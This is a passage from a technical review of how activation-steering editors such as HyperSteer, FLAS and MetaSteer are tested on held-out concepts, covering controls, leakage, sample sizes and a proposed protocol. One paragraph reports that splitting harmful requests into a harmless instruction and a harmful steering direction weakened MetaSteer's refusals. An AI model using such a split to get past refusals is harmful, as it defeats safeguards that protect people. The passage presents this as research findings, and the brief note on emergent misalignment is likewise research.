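A held-out split should therefore come with a control edit on the same new examples, and the right control depends on the claim. Random edits can test whether any edit of that size would work. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses them to study why fine-tuning on narrow bad examples can make a model misbehave more broadly. Removing a particular subspace from the activations during fine-tuning reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions had no effect.

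*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports the effect of a DAS subspace only as its margin above a random subspace and a cruder swap. It also tests whether the effect transfers to other types of example. This is a better test than a held-out score alone, but comparison with a random subspace can't show whether the training objective inflated the effect, because a direction trained to have a large effect will usually beat a random one whether or not the network uses it.

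Whole-state patching can reveal that inflation, but it says little about whether the edit is specific to one concept. Copying Tokyo's whole activation into a prompt about Paris would tend to change the language as well as the continent. A convincing test of a continent subspace would report four results on new cities:

- the effect of the fitted swap on the continent
- the effect of a random swap with the same number of dimensions
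- the effect of whole-state patching
- how often the fitted swap leaves the language unchanged

If the fitted swap has a larger effect than whole-state patching, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend attributing the difference to the training objective. If whole-state patching has no effect at a location, they advise against treating the fitted effect as evidence that the network uses that location. Their full check takes at most five extra model runs per pair and no training. The same logic applies to editors conditioned on a concept description, since the training objective could also contribute to a good score on new descriptions.

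Whole-state patching also has limits as a reference. When the network spreads information over several tokens, patching only one of them can miss part of that information's effect. Patching can also overshoot, because an activation from one input may interact with the rest of another in unusual ways. In one model, copying the activations at two words had about 120% of the effect of replacing the whole input. Whole-state patching is still the right comparison for a learned swap at the same location, but the original inputs can produce a larger effect.

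## Networks that steer toward any described concept

An editor that accepts descriptions needs no new fitting for each concept, unlike a DAS subspace. Researchers train such editors on thousands of descriptions, then score them on descriptions left out of training. This is the most direct held-out test for any tool that changes activations, but it only works if the new descriptions really differ from those used in training.

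### HyperSteer: one network writes a vector for another

HyperSteer leaves the language model's weights fixed and trains a second network, a hypernetwork, to produce steering vectors for it. The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the language model with some of the later layers removed, so it can already process English. Its inputs are a description *s* and the language model's activations on the user's request *x*. At every layer, a mechanism called cross-attention lets the hypernetwork draw information from those activations. A small final network then turns the hypernetwork's last activation into a vector Δ, which HyperSteer adds at every token:

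*h*′ = *h* + Δ(*s*, *x*)

Each training example from AxBench combines a request and a description with a response *y* that expresses the concept. Training adjusts the hypernetwork to minimise

−Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁; *h*′),

which makes the steered model more likely to write the example response, token by token. Nobody has to supply a correct steering vector. Sun and colleagues also tried supplying one. They trained a simpler version to copy the vectors Δ* that ReFT-r1 had learned for each concept separately, minimising

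1 − cos(Δ, Δ*) + ‖Δ − Δ*‖².

In a small test, the copying version scored 0.375 on held-out concepts and the same design with the usual loss scored 0.340, so the choice of loss made little difference.

Using the request's activations greatly improved scores on held-out concepts. With Gemma-2-2B, a version whose vector depended only on the description scored 0.373. Adding the text of the request to the description raised this to 0.480, and the full version, which uses the activations, scored 0.608. The version with added text had the smallest relative drop from held-in to held-out concepts (12%, compared with 18% for the full version and 27% for the description alone), but the full version is still the better choice for a new concept because its held-out score is higher.

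### FLAS: several small steps

FLAS uses a velocity field, a function that gives a direction and speed of movement at each point in representation space. A network *v* takes the current activation, a time and the description *c*, and outputs the velocity. Starting from *h*₀ = *h*, FLAS takes *N* steps:

*h*ₖ₊₁ = *h*ₖ + (*T*/*N*) *v*(*h*ₖ, *kT*/*N*, *c*), for *k* = 0, …, *N* − 1

The total time *T* sets the steering strength. In the main tests, *T* = 2 and *N* = 3, so FLAS computes the velocity at times 0, 2/3 and 4/3, and each time adds two thirds of it to the activation. The language model then continues from the final activation.

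FLAS processes the description with the language model's own token embeddings and first two layers, which stay fixed. Cross-attention then combines the result with the activation, and further layers compute the velocity. FLAS does this separately at each token, so the edit varies along the text. Jin and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.294 between the edits at different tokens, whereas it would be 1 for HyperSteer, whose edits all point in the same direction.

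FLAS trains on the same kind of next-token loss as HyperSteer, plus a penalty:

loss = next-token loss + 0.1 × average of cos(*v̄*ᵢ, *v̄*ⱼ)

Here *v̄*ᵢ is the last-step velocity for example *i*, averaged over its tokens. The penalty is averaged over pairs of examples with different concepts. It makes the network less likely to settle on one direction for every concept, which is a risk early in training. *T* varies randomly between 0.5 and 2 during training so that one network learns to steer at many strengths.

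The two editors also differ in size and speed. For Gemma-2-2B, HyperSteer has about 2.6 billion trainable weights and FLAS has 98 million. HyperSteer computes its vector once, which makes prompt processing 3.5 times slower but barely slows generation. FLAS makes prompt processing 1.6 times slower and generation 1.5 times slower, because it computes a new edit for every token.

### Scores on held-out concepts

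Scores in the table use AxBench's scale from 0 to 2. The relative loss is the gap divided by the held-in score, so a negative loss means the score was higher on held-out concepts than on held-in ones.

| Method | Model | Held-in | Held-out | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer | Gemma-2-2B | 0.742 | 0.608 | 18.1% |
| HyperSteer | Gemma-2-9B | 1.091 | 0.934 | 14.4% |
| FLAS | Gemma-2-2B | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.0% |
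| FLAS | Gemma-2-9B | 1.185 | 1.113 | 6.1% |
| Prompting | Gemma-2-2B | 0.731 | 0.762 | −4.2% |
| Prompting | Gemma-2-9B | 1.075 | 1.091 | −1.5% |

HyperSteer is noticeably less effective on new concepts but still useful. Its scores on held-out concepts are higher than those of ReFT-r1 vectors on the concepts they were fitted to (0.509 and 0.630 for the two models). So describing a new concept to HyperSteer seems to work better than collecting examples and fitting a ReFT-r1 vector.

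FLAS loses almost nothing on the smaller model. It loses 0.072 on the larger model, about six times as much, and this loss is probably not just noise. It is roughly twice its standard error if scores vary between concepts about as much as they do on the smaller model.

Some of these comparisons are less certain because the numbers come from different papers. AxBench does not publish its list of held-out concepts, so Jin and colleagues set aside 500 of AxBench's roughly 16,000 concepts at random and used 100 of those for the score in the table. They took the scores for HyperSteer and prompting from earlier papers, which used other concepts, so we can't use prompting's scores to correct the FLAS gap for the difficulty of the two lists, as we can for HyperSteer. The correction that would raise the FLAS gap to 0.041 on the smaller model is therefore not valid.

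The choice of concept list probably matters little for the largest differences. Jin and colleagues tested FLAS on all 500 held-out concepts and it scored 1.003, with five groups of 100 averaging between 0.994 and 1.023. A different random list is unlikely to remove a lead of 0.407 over HyperSteer or 0.253 over prompting on Gemma-2-2B. Jin and colleagues describe FLAS as the first learned method to beat prompting consistently, but on the larger Gemma-2-9B it leads by only 0.022, which a different list could easily reverse.

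One difference between the papers works against FLAS. It used the same strength for every concept, whereas AxBench tunes the strength for each one.

### Training on more concepts

Both editors get better at new concepts as the number of training concepts grows. Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on sets of 10 to about 16,000 concepts and found that each tenfold increase raised its score on held-out concepts by roughly the same amount.

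Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on 9, 500, about 1,900, about 5,500 and 16,000 concepts and tested every version on the same held-out list. With 9 concepts, most scores were close to zero. The average score rose with each larger training set and passed the 0.762 scored by prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts, with no clear sign of levelling off at 16,000. Most of the improvement was in how strongly the concept appeared, while relevance and fluency stayed about the same. For the versions trained on 500 or 1,900 concepts, a longer flow time *T* made up some of the difference.

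The number of responses grew with the number of concepts. At 72 responses per concept, 500 concepts provide 36,000 responses and 16,000 concepts provide over a million. The FLAS curve therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having more varied concepts rather than simply more responses.

The amount of training data seems to matter. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues trained both editors, FLAS and HyperSteer, on 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144. FLAS then improved the overall score by 0.05 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.17 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.62 and 0.85 in a separate test with the full data. HyperSteer kept more of its effect, with gains of 0.25 and 0.71 compared with 0.58 and 0.91. To test the effect of concept variety separately, researchers could fix the total at, say, 36,000 examples and spread them over 500, 2,000 or 10,000 concepts.

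Enlarging the hypernetwork also improved scores more on new concepts than on familiar ones. When Sun and colleagues increased it from 2 to 20 layers, the held-out score rose from 0.549 to 0.623 and the held-in score from 0.707 to 0.733. This evidence is only suggestive, because they used a small test set and trained for a single pass through the data. But it makes it less likely that FLAS generalizes better simply because a smaller network has less room to memorise concepts.

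### What FLAS needs to work

Jin and colleagues also removed or changed parts of FLAS and retrained it. The table shows held-out scores on Gemma-2-2B.

| Version of FLAS | Held-out score |
|---|---|
| Standard, three steps | 1.015 |
| No access to the description | 0.109 |
| One step | 0.837 |
| Two steps | 0.970 |
| Ten steps | 1.020 |
| No penalty for similar directions | 0.932 |
| No sharing of information between tokens | 0.969 |

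Without the description, FLAS almost completely fails. Its success on new concepts therefore can't come from some general edit that suits any concept.

Taking several steps helps FLAS, but its one-step version still scores 0.229 above HyperSteer. The extra steps are therefore not the main reason for FLAS's lead, unless the different concept lists distort the comparison. Unlike HyperSteer, one-step FLAS computes a separate edit for each token.

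With ten steps, Jin and colleagues could follow the path of each edit. The paths for different concepts began in a shared direction, then bent sharply towards regions specific to each concept. The network may be able to learn the shared part once from all its training concepts and reuse it for new ones, though the experiments don't test this.

### How new are the new concepts?

FLAS fails without a description, which shows that it uses the description but does not show how it handles an unfamiliar one. It might derive the edit from the meaning of the words, or it might produce roughly the edit it learned for the most similar training concept.

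The second possibility is a serious concern because the training and test concepts are labels from the same SAE dictionaries, which contain closely related labels. Jin and colleagues' examples include the target concepts "numerical references or identifiers" and "numbers and their related formatting in data representation". A random split can easily put one label from such a pair in the training set and the other in the test set.

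One could check for this by replacing each held-out description with the closest one from training, running the editor and grading the output for the original concept. If the score barely fell, the original score would mostly show that the editor had already learned something similar. A large fall would be good evidence that the editor uses the details of the new description.

The shared source also makes the test concepts similar in kind. Most are short phrases about topics or features of text. Both the training responses and the concept grades depend on whether the concept appears in the text, so an editor can do well by learning to make the model mention the described concept. This generalization is useful, but it may not extend to behaviours. For a concept like "deception", a response that discusses deception could get a good grade without being deceptive.

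Bad answers can also score well, since none of the three grades covers accuracy. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the user asks why stars are hard to see from a city, and the concept is "numerical references or identifiers". The FLAS answer says that, according to a US government agency, 181,000 artificial lights illuminate the night sky, and it adds an incoherent figure of $1,200 for environmental damage. It scored 1.20, while the answer from prompting, which explained light pollution without adding numbers, scored 0.

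Jin and colleagues also trained FLAS for Qwen3-4B, using the same concepts from Gemma's SAEs, and it scored 0.960 on held-out concepts. So the concepts don't have to come from the dictionary of the model being steered. It is a poor comparison to set this score against prompting's 0.762 on Gemma-2-2B, as Jin and colleagues do, because prompting works much better on Qwen3-4B. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) tested prompting on AxBench with a more generous way of averaging, and it scored 1.05 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.53 on Qwen3-4B.

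### Benefits and side effects in SteerScope

Yang and colleagues compared HyperSteer, FLAS and prompting under the same conditions, but they trained both editors on the 500 concepts used in the test. The results are therefore held-in scores, which don't show how the editors handle new concepts. The table shows changes from the unsteered model on English requests.

| Method | Overall gain, 2B | Overall gain, 9B | Concept gain, 9B | Relevance loss, 9B | Fluency loss, 9B |
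|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.84 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| HyperSteer | 0.58 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| FLAS | 0.62 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Prompting has the best overall gain on both models, even though the editors were trained on these concepts. On Gemma-2-9B, both editors produce responses that express the concept more strongly than prompted responses do but are much less relevant to the request.

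Prompting's advantage on SteerScope's wider set of side effects depends little on their weights. The total weights eleven measures equally, so Yang and colleagues recalculated it with a million random sets of weights for each model. In over 99.8% of these sets, no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When they concentrated the weight on a few measures, this still held in 89% of sets for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

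FLAS did much worse here than in its developers' tests, and the smaller training set is a likely reason. In Jin and colleagues' scaling experiment, the version trained on 500 concepts also scored below prompting. Yang and colleagues also used a smaller hypernetwork for HyperSteer, with four layers. Their results give good reason to doubt editors trained on a few hundred concepts, but may underestimate editors trained on 16,000.

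How much steering weakens in other languages also depends on the model. On Gemma-2-9B, FLAS kept 70% of its overall gain in those languages and HyperSteer kept 76%, compared with 43% and 57% on the smaller model. FLAS still expressed concepts fairly strongly on the larger model, with a gain of 1.01 in the other languages and 1.15 in English.

### Later editors

UniSteer, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *UniSteer*, is also based on a velocity field but learns it differently. FLAS learns from the text that the steered model should write, whereas UniSteer learns what activations usually look like for each description. Training mixes random noise *a*₀ with a real activation *a*₁,

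*a*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*a*₀ + *t* *a*₁,

and minimises the average of

‖*v*(*a*ₜ, *t*, *c*) − (*a*₁ − *a*₀)‖².

The learned velocity can thus turn noise into a plausible activation for the description *c*. To edit an activation, UniSteer moves it partway back towards noise using a description of its current state, then forward again using the target description. Moving it further back allows a larger change.

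The same network can also detect described concepts. It moves an activation partway back towards noise, rebuilds it under each candidate description, and picks the description that gives the smallest error. Unlike a probe, it would not need labelled examples of each new concept. Shi and colleagues tested whether it could tell toxic from non-toxic text. The training data included examples about harmful and harmless behaviour, so this is not a clear test of a held-out concept.

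Their steering test has a similar problem. Shi and colleagues trained UniSteer on a random subset of AxBench's data and tested it on ten AxBench concepts. That subset may contain the ten concepts, so they may not be held out, even though the network wasn't fitted to each one separately.

*HyperTransport* (2026) applies hypernetworks to image generators. Its network predicts an edit from a description such as "Van Gogh style". It covers only concepts that affect the whole image, such as styles and colour palettes, so success on new styles would not show that it could change a single object.

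MetaSteer changes the language model's weights instead of adding anything to its activations. It trains one small set of extra weights for the attention layers and uses the same set for every concept. The concept's description goes into the user's message, below the request, under the heading "Steering Direction". MetaSteer is therefore close to fine-tuning a model to follow steering prompts. Running the original model on the same messages would show how much the fine-tuning adds.

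Training uses pairs of responses to the same request, one that expresses the concept (*y*⁺) and one that does not (*y*⁻). The loss is

−log σ(β[*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)]),

where *r*(*y*) is how much the extra weights have raised the log-probability of response *y*, and β is a constant. Minimising the loss makes the model favour the response with the concept more than it did before.

Jafari and colleagues split their data by concept. For the Qwen and Llama models, they used 15,771 concepts for training, 2,102 for validation and 3,155 for testing. The same 142 requests appear in all three parts, so they rely on outside benchmarks to test new requests. On one of these, AxBench, MetaSteer scored higher than prompting on all six models. It scored 1.51 against 1.05 for prompting on Gemma-2-2B, and 1.59 against 1.53 on Qwen3-4B.

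These scores are not comparable with those for HyperSteer and FLAS, because Jafari and colleagues appear to average each grade over all responses before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one response gets 2 on all three grades, and another gets 0 for the concept and 2 on the other two. Their harmonic means are 2 and 0, which average 1. Averaging the grades first gives 1, 2 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.5. Jafari and colleagues also report only one AxBench score per model, so there is no held-in score for calculating a gap.

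Some of the concepts used to test MetaSteer don't come from SAE labels, which makes the tests more useful. In one benchmark, the description tells the model to respond in a particular language. MetaSteer beat the best method previously reported for that benchmark on all six models, for example by 85.8 to 81.1 out of 100 on Gemma-2-2B. Another benchmark covers personality traits, but both MetaSteer and the comparison method scored at least 4.92 out of 5, too close to the maximum to tell them apart.

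Jafari and colleagues also checked whether MetaSteer damages the model's general abilities. On the six main models, accuracy on a broad knowledge test never fell by more than 0.55 percentage points. However, the check compared each model with and without the extra weights on ordinary questions, apparently with no concept in the prompt, whereas SteerScope's tests measure side effects while the model is being steered.

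An editor that accepts any description will also accept harmful ones. Jafari and colleagues split each of 100 harmful requests into a harmless instruction and a harmful steering direction, and found that MetaSteer could weaken refusals in some cases.

They also tested whether descriptions change a model's decisions as well as what it writes about. They steered models towards five emotions in games about dividing money, then checked whether offers and acceptances moved in the same direction as they do for people. A match earned two points, an unclear change one and a mismatch none, for a maximum of 30. MetaSteer averaged 17.8 over the six models, and the comparison method averaged 15.2. Changes in random directions would average 15, so the descriptions had at most a weak effect on the models' decisions.

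## How concepts are held out, and what can go wrong

Researchers fitted HyperSteer, FLAS and MetaSteer on some descriptions and scored them on others. This test design comes from image recognition, where researchers have used it since at least 2009 and have run into several problems with it.

### Seen and unseen classes

Zero-shot learning means recognising a category without any labelled examples of it. Lampert and colleagues published an influential method in 2009, using photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They fitted classifiers for attributes such as "spots" and "claws" on 40 of the animals, then identified the other ten from lists of their attributes. Like a description given to FLAS, the list for a leopard specified a concept without providing any examples.

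Newer systems use text in place of attribute lists. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, can compare a photograph with any class name. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) fitted an extra layer that breaks CLIP's choices down into named attributes, such as having feathers. They fitted it on 80% of the classes in each dataset (the seen classes) and held out the other 20% for testing (the unseen classes).

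The test can limit the possible answers to the unseen classes, or it can include the seen classes too, which researchers call "generalized" zero-shot learning. Including the seen classes can reveal a bias towards them. On a dataset with 100 classes, 20 of them unseen, the layer correctly classified 85.1% of images from unseen classes when it chose among those 20, and 69.0% when it chose among all 100. CLIP without the layer fell almost as far, from 85.5% to 70.7%, so most of the drop came from having more options.

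The usual summary of a generalized test is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on seen classes (*S*) and on unseen classes (*U*):

*H* = 2*SU* / (*S* + *U*)

The layer scored 67.5% on seen classes and 69.0% on unseen ones, so *H* is 68.2%. A system that recognised every seen class and no unseen ones would have an *H* of 0%, although its ordinary average would be 50%.

The tests of HyperSteer and FLAS have no equivalent of generalized testing, because each editor receives one description at a time. Such testing matters more for a detector in an audit, which has to distinguish new behaviours from further cases of familiar ones.

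When Xian and colleagues compared the main zero-shot methods in 2019, they found that some "unseen" classes in standard benchmarks were not really unseen, because earlier researchers had trained the image features on a large collection that included them. CLIP has a similar problem on a larger scale, since its training captions probably mention most everyday classes. Ozdemir and colleagues took their attributes from a language model that received each dataset's class names, apparently including the unseen ones. Anyone who calls a concept held out therefore has to specify which part of the system had no access to it.

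### From random concepts to planted ones

The weakest common design is to pick the held-out concepts at random from the same list as the concepts used for fitting, as Jin and colleagues did for FLAS. The resulting score is a good guide to how the tool will perform on another concept from that list, but poor evidence about how it will perform on other kinds of concept.

If the list of concepts is short, researchers can leave out each concept in turn. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, gave models lists of four words from one category, such as four sports. They measured how the earlier words changed the activation at the last word, and fitted a linear map to predict this change from the average of the words' input embeddings. They fitted the map on all categories but one, then tested it on the category left out.

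Lepori and colleagues used 94–108 categories, depending on the model, ranging from birds to prime numbers to positive personal qualities. On left-out categories, the linear map did at least as well as a more flexible neural network, so much of what it learned applies across categories. But any close relatives of the left-out category were still in the fitting data. The researchers also warn that the categories are all fairly familiar, and that the results may not extend to rarer or more complex ones.

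A stronger design removes every example of a category from the training data. In *Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation*, Bosch, Anthes and colleagues (2025) trained a system to use a brain scan to describe what a person is looking at. They trained one version without scans of people viewing zebras, another without surfers and a third without airplanes. They chose these categories because their captions were unlike most others in the data, which should make the test harder.

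The version trained without zebras described them as horses or giraffes. But when Bosch and colleagues asked it whether the person had seen a zebra, a surfer or an airplane, it chose "zebra" every time it gave a valid answer. The version trained without surfers was also always right about surfers, while the version trained without airplanes was right about airplanes 58.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The models could have worked by elimination, picking the unfamiliar option whenever a scan resembled neither of the familiar ones. The researchers therefore trained another version without any of the three categories, and it also did well. But the test still requires including the right answer among the options, which an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour can't do.

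Leaving out a whole family of related tasks is harder still. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, looked for internal codes that a model reuses for many later operations, such as comparing two relations or updating a program's variables. They fitted the codes on 16 operations in each of three families. Performance declined least on new operations from the same families, more on new combinations and new text templates, and most when they fitted on two families and tested on the third. (Withheld combinations, which also appeared in the synthetic tests of SAEs, can be added to any other split.)

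A single held-out score can't show how quickly performance falls as the test moves away from the fitting data. Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026), in *DiMaS*, addressed this by testing at several distances. They edited the activations of two robot-control models to make a simulated arm move more slowly, using three suites of ten tasks each. They compared four settings:

- fit on some starting positions of one task, test on other starting positions of that task
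- fit on some starting positions of every task in a suite, test on the others
- fit on some tasks in a suite, test on the remaining tasks
- fit on one suite, test on another

The arm slowed down in every setting, and the change was statistically significant at the 1% level in all but two cases. One exception was the transfer to the most varied suite (*p* = 0.032). The other was on the same suite in the supposedly easiest setting, where the edit was fitted to a single task (*p* = 0.09). Performance therefore depends on the amount and variety of fitting data as well as on distance. All these new settings involve one concept, slowness, but the same design would work for new concepts. A researcher could test an editor on a new topic from a familiar family, then on a family left out of training, then on concepts from an unrelated list.

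The strongest design is to plant the concept, as in the secret-word models. Researchers can keep a planted concept out of a tool's fitting data more reliably than a natural one, particularly if they invent it instead of using a familiar word such as "moon". But planted concepts may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so this design works best alongside other tests.

Ma and colleagues used planting to check how often their method was wrong, though they planted structures rather than concepts. They trained 16 small transformers, each built to route information in one of four ways, and had the method identify the routing without access to the labels. It got 14 right. It wrongly reported a shared code in one of the 12 models that had none, a false positive rate of 8.3%, which exceeded the researchers' tolerance of 5%.

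Twelve models are too few to check that tolerance. Even with no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 22% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 models with no errors.

### How held-out concepts leak back in

Near-synonyms are a serious problem for random splits. Jin and colleagues trained on all but 500 of AxBench's 16,000 concepts. If a held-out concept has one near-synonym among the 16,000, there is a 97% chance that the near-synonym was in the training set. If it has two, the chance that at least one was in the training set is 99.9%.

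This also affects how to read their scaling experiment, in which the score on new concepts rose with the number of training concepts. The chance that a given near-synonym was in the training set rose too, from 3% with 500 concepts to 12% with 1,900, 34% with 5,500 and 97% with the full set. Some of the improvement may come from having more near-synonyms to copy. Grouping similar concepts before the split, and keeping each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, would prevent this.

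Held-out concepts can also remain in the training data under other labels. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) took unusual care to prevent this. They built systems that connect an image model to a language model, and trained the connection on image-text pairs. Both models had already learned concepts such as "zebra" and "pizza", but the researchers removed those concepts from the pairs. The table shows how often each system then detected the concepts in new images.

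| System | Concepts removed from the pairs | Full data |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, 210 million parameters | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Captioning, 210 million parameters | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 21.5% | 87.3% |

Gideoni and colleagues removed every image-caption pair whose caption contained the concept's name. They also used CLIP to remove images that looked like the concept, in case a caption had mislabeled one, such as by calling a zebra a giraffe. In LLaVA, they replaced the usual CLIP image model with one trained only to classify images, because CLIP had already learned to connect images with text.

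Even so, they initially missed captions that spelled "toothbrush" as "tooth brush". About 20 of these image-caption pairs got through, and the large model became much better at detecting toothbrushes. They fixed that leak but acknowledge that others may remain. The large model still detected pizza much more often than any other concept, and they couldn't tell whether a leak or the model's size caused this. A stricter image filter roughly halved the large model's accuracy on the held-out concepts. That is consistent with leakage, but the stricter filter would also have removed images that only resembled the concepts.

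Removing a concept from ordinary text is even harder. One of Jin and colleagues' target concepts is "phrases indicating time indicators or duration", and such phrases appear in text about almost anything. Researchers can hold out the label for a concept like this, but probably not the concept itself. They should report which one they held out.

Tuning the steering strength on the test questions is a less obvious leak. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) tests steering on 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas, and keeps each test question's highest score across steering strengths. If steering worked half the time at each of five strengths, independently, a user who picked one strength would succeed 50% of the time, but at least one of the five would succeed 97% of the time. The inflation will be smaller in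 practice because outputs at neighbouring strengths are not independent, but users still don't have the scores needed to pick the best output.

AxBench mostly avoids this inflation because it tunes and scores on different requests, but it chooses a separate strength for each concept, so every tool still has one setting fitted to the test concept. Yang and colleagues choose one strength per method using all the test concepts, and acknowledge that this inflates the scores somewhat. The bias is probably small when the same strength is used for 500 concepts. Jin and colleagues don't explain how they chose the single strength for FLAS. The cleanest option is to choose the strength on a separate set of concepts used in neither fitting nor testing.

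Scores can also be biased when the same model writes the training examples and grades the outputs. Sun and colleagues report using GPT-4o-mini for both with HyperSteer. If GPT-4o-mini misinterprets a concept description, HyperSteer can learn the error and still get a good grade. This bias can affect both held-in and held-out concepts, so the gap between them wouldn't reveal it. Yang and colleagues used a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to write the examples, but kept GPT-4o-mini as the judge. To measure the judge's effect, researchers could grade the same outputs with a second model and have people check a sample.

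### How many concepts a score needs

Jin and colleagues tested FLAS on 100 held-out concepts with ten prompts each. They averaged the ten scores for each concept, and these averages had a standard deviation of 0.241. The standard error of the overall score is therefore

0.241 / √100 = 0.024.

The standard error would be 0.076 with 10 concepts and 0.011 with 500. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so 10 concepts would give a score of roughly 1.0 ± 0.15. Jin and colleagues also ran all 500 held-out concepts and got a standard error of 0.010, very close to the estimated 0.011.

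Some of the HyperSteer results may be unreliable because they come from only ten concepts. Sun and colleagues compared hypernetworks of different sizes on AxBench's ten-concept test set. On new concepts, the score was 0.549 with 2 layers and 0.623 with 20. If HyperSteer's scores vary between concepts about as much as FLAS's do, this difference is about one standard error of either score.

More prompts per concept help little, because they reduce only the variance within concepts. Individual scores for the same concept had a standard deviation of about 0.427, so averaging ten of them leaves a variance of 0.427²/10 = 0.018. The concept averages had a total variance of 0.241² = 0.058, so the other 0.040 is variance between concepts. Even with unlimited prompts, the mean over 100 concepts would still have a standard error of 0.020. The table uses these variances to compare ways of allocating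 the same effort.

| Concepts | Prompts per concept | Total outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.011 |

The gap between held-in and held-out scores is noisier than either score, because the two lists contain different concepts. With 100 concepts on each list and the same spread, its standard error is √2 × 0.024 = 0.034. FLAS's gap of 0.010 on the smaller Gemma model is therefore compatible with a true gap from about −0.06 to 0.08. Researchers would need about 360 concepts on each list to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05.

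Comparing two tools takes fewer concepts if both are tested on the same ones, because differences in difficulty between concepts partly cancel out. When Jin and colleagues removed the part of FLAS that shares information between tokens, the score fell by 0.046. Their paired test implies a standard error of 0.021, so the drop was statistically significant. If the two versions had been tested on separate lists of 100 concepts each, the standard error would have been about 0.034, and the same drop could easily have been chance.

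The number of held-out concepts needed for a test also depends on the tool. When Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on only 500 concepts, the standard deviation between held-out concepts rose to 0.364. That version worked well for some new concepts and badly for others, so its average was less precise and less useful to someone with a particular concept in mind.

These calculations treat the concepts as independent. If 100 test concepts come from ten families and performance depends mostly on the family, the standard error will be closer to that for ten concepts. The stronger designs therefore tend to give less precise results. Bosch and colleagues held out three categories, and Ma and colleagues had three families. Gideoni and colleagues used only five concepts for their small systems, so even the retrieval system trained on the full data has a 95% interval from 47.3% to 99.4%. Holding out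 each family in turn makes better use of a few families but requires refitting the tool each time.

### What to compare the score with

Prompting shows how well the model can already express a concept, but the result depends on the prompt's wording. In AxBench's prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes a custom prompt for each concept, so the baseline gets help from another model. Yang and colleagues also include a fixed template that inserts the concept description unchanged. The template is the fairer comparison for an editor that receives only the description, while the custom prompt is closer to what a determined user would do.

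A random direction is a useful control here, as it was for fitted edits. Yang and colleagues make theirs by shuffling the labels on the examples and taking the difference in means. For groups of *n* examples each, the shuffled difference has a covariance of about 2Σ/*n*, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. It therefore tends to point along directions in which activations vary, which should make it a stricter control than a direction drawn uniformly at random. However, it is usually shorter than the real difference, so researchers should rescale it to the same length.

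Another concept's vector is also a useful control. Lepori and colleagues made a steering vector for each category and used it to raise the probability of four words they had left out when making it. Neither a random vector nor a different category's vector had much effect, so the result wasn't due to steering in general. For an editor that accepts descriptions, the equivalent control is to give it the wrong description and grade the output for the right concept.

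Finally, a tool fitted directly to the test concept shows how much is lost by leaving that concept out. If *s* is a score on the test concept, a simple measure is

share recovered = (*s*(held out) − *s*(random)) / (*s*(fitted directly) − *s*(random)).

Gideoni and colleagues' full-data column provides this comparison. If a random system would detect almost nothing, the large model without the concepts achieved about 25% (21.5/87.3) of its performance with them.

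The comparison is weaker for HyperSteer, because Sun and colleagues did not fit ReFT-r1 to the held-out concepts, so the two tools' scores come from different lists of concepts. A directly fitted tool is also a useful reference but not an upper limit. The share can be greater than 1, because a vector fitted to one concept's examples can do worse than an editor that has learned from thousands of other concepts.

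Lepori and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the similarity their map could reach by shuffling the four words in each list and comparing the resulting change in the activation with the original change. The two changes had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.6, and the map couldn't be expected to do better than that because it ignores word order. On new lists from familiar categories, it reached over 80% of the limit at most layers, so the raw similarity greatly understates how well it did.

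### A protocol assembled from these parts

The protocol below is a synthesis of the studies above and not an established standard. It is written for an editor that accepts descriptions.

1. **Define what is new.** Write down which concepts count as held out, and from what: the editor's labels, its training text or the underlying model. If the instructions for labelling an old concept also work for the "new" one, the test only changes the setting.
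2. **Use two sources of concepts.** Take one list from the same source as the training concepts and another from somewhere unrelated, such as forum tags or a human word study. Include behaviours as well as topics.
3. **Group before splitting.** Put near-synonyms together, then put related groups into families, and never divide a group of near-synonyms between fitting and testing.
4. **Hold out at several distances.** Test new groups from familiar families, whole new families, the unrelated list and, if possible, a few invented concepts planted in a copy of the model.
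5. **Search the training data.** Look for names, spelling variants and related word forms, then use a classifier to find examples that don't mention the name. Repeat the test with a stricter filter and see whether the score falls.
6. **Fix the settings.** Choose the strength, layer and any thresholds on a separate set of concepts, and don't change them after looking at the test scores.
7. **Choose the number of concepts.** Run a small pilot to estimate the spread between concepts, then calculate how many are needed to detect a gap that would matter. Add concepts before adding prompts.
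8. **Run the baselines on the same concepts and requests.** Include a fixed prompt, a random direction of equal length, the editor with a wrong description and a tool fitted directly to each test concept.
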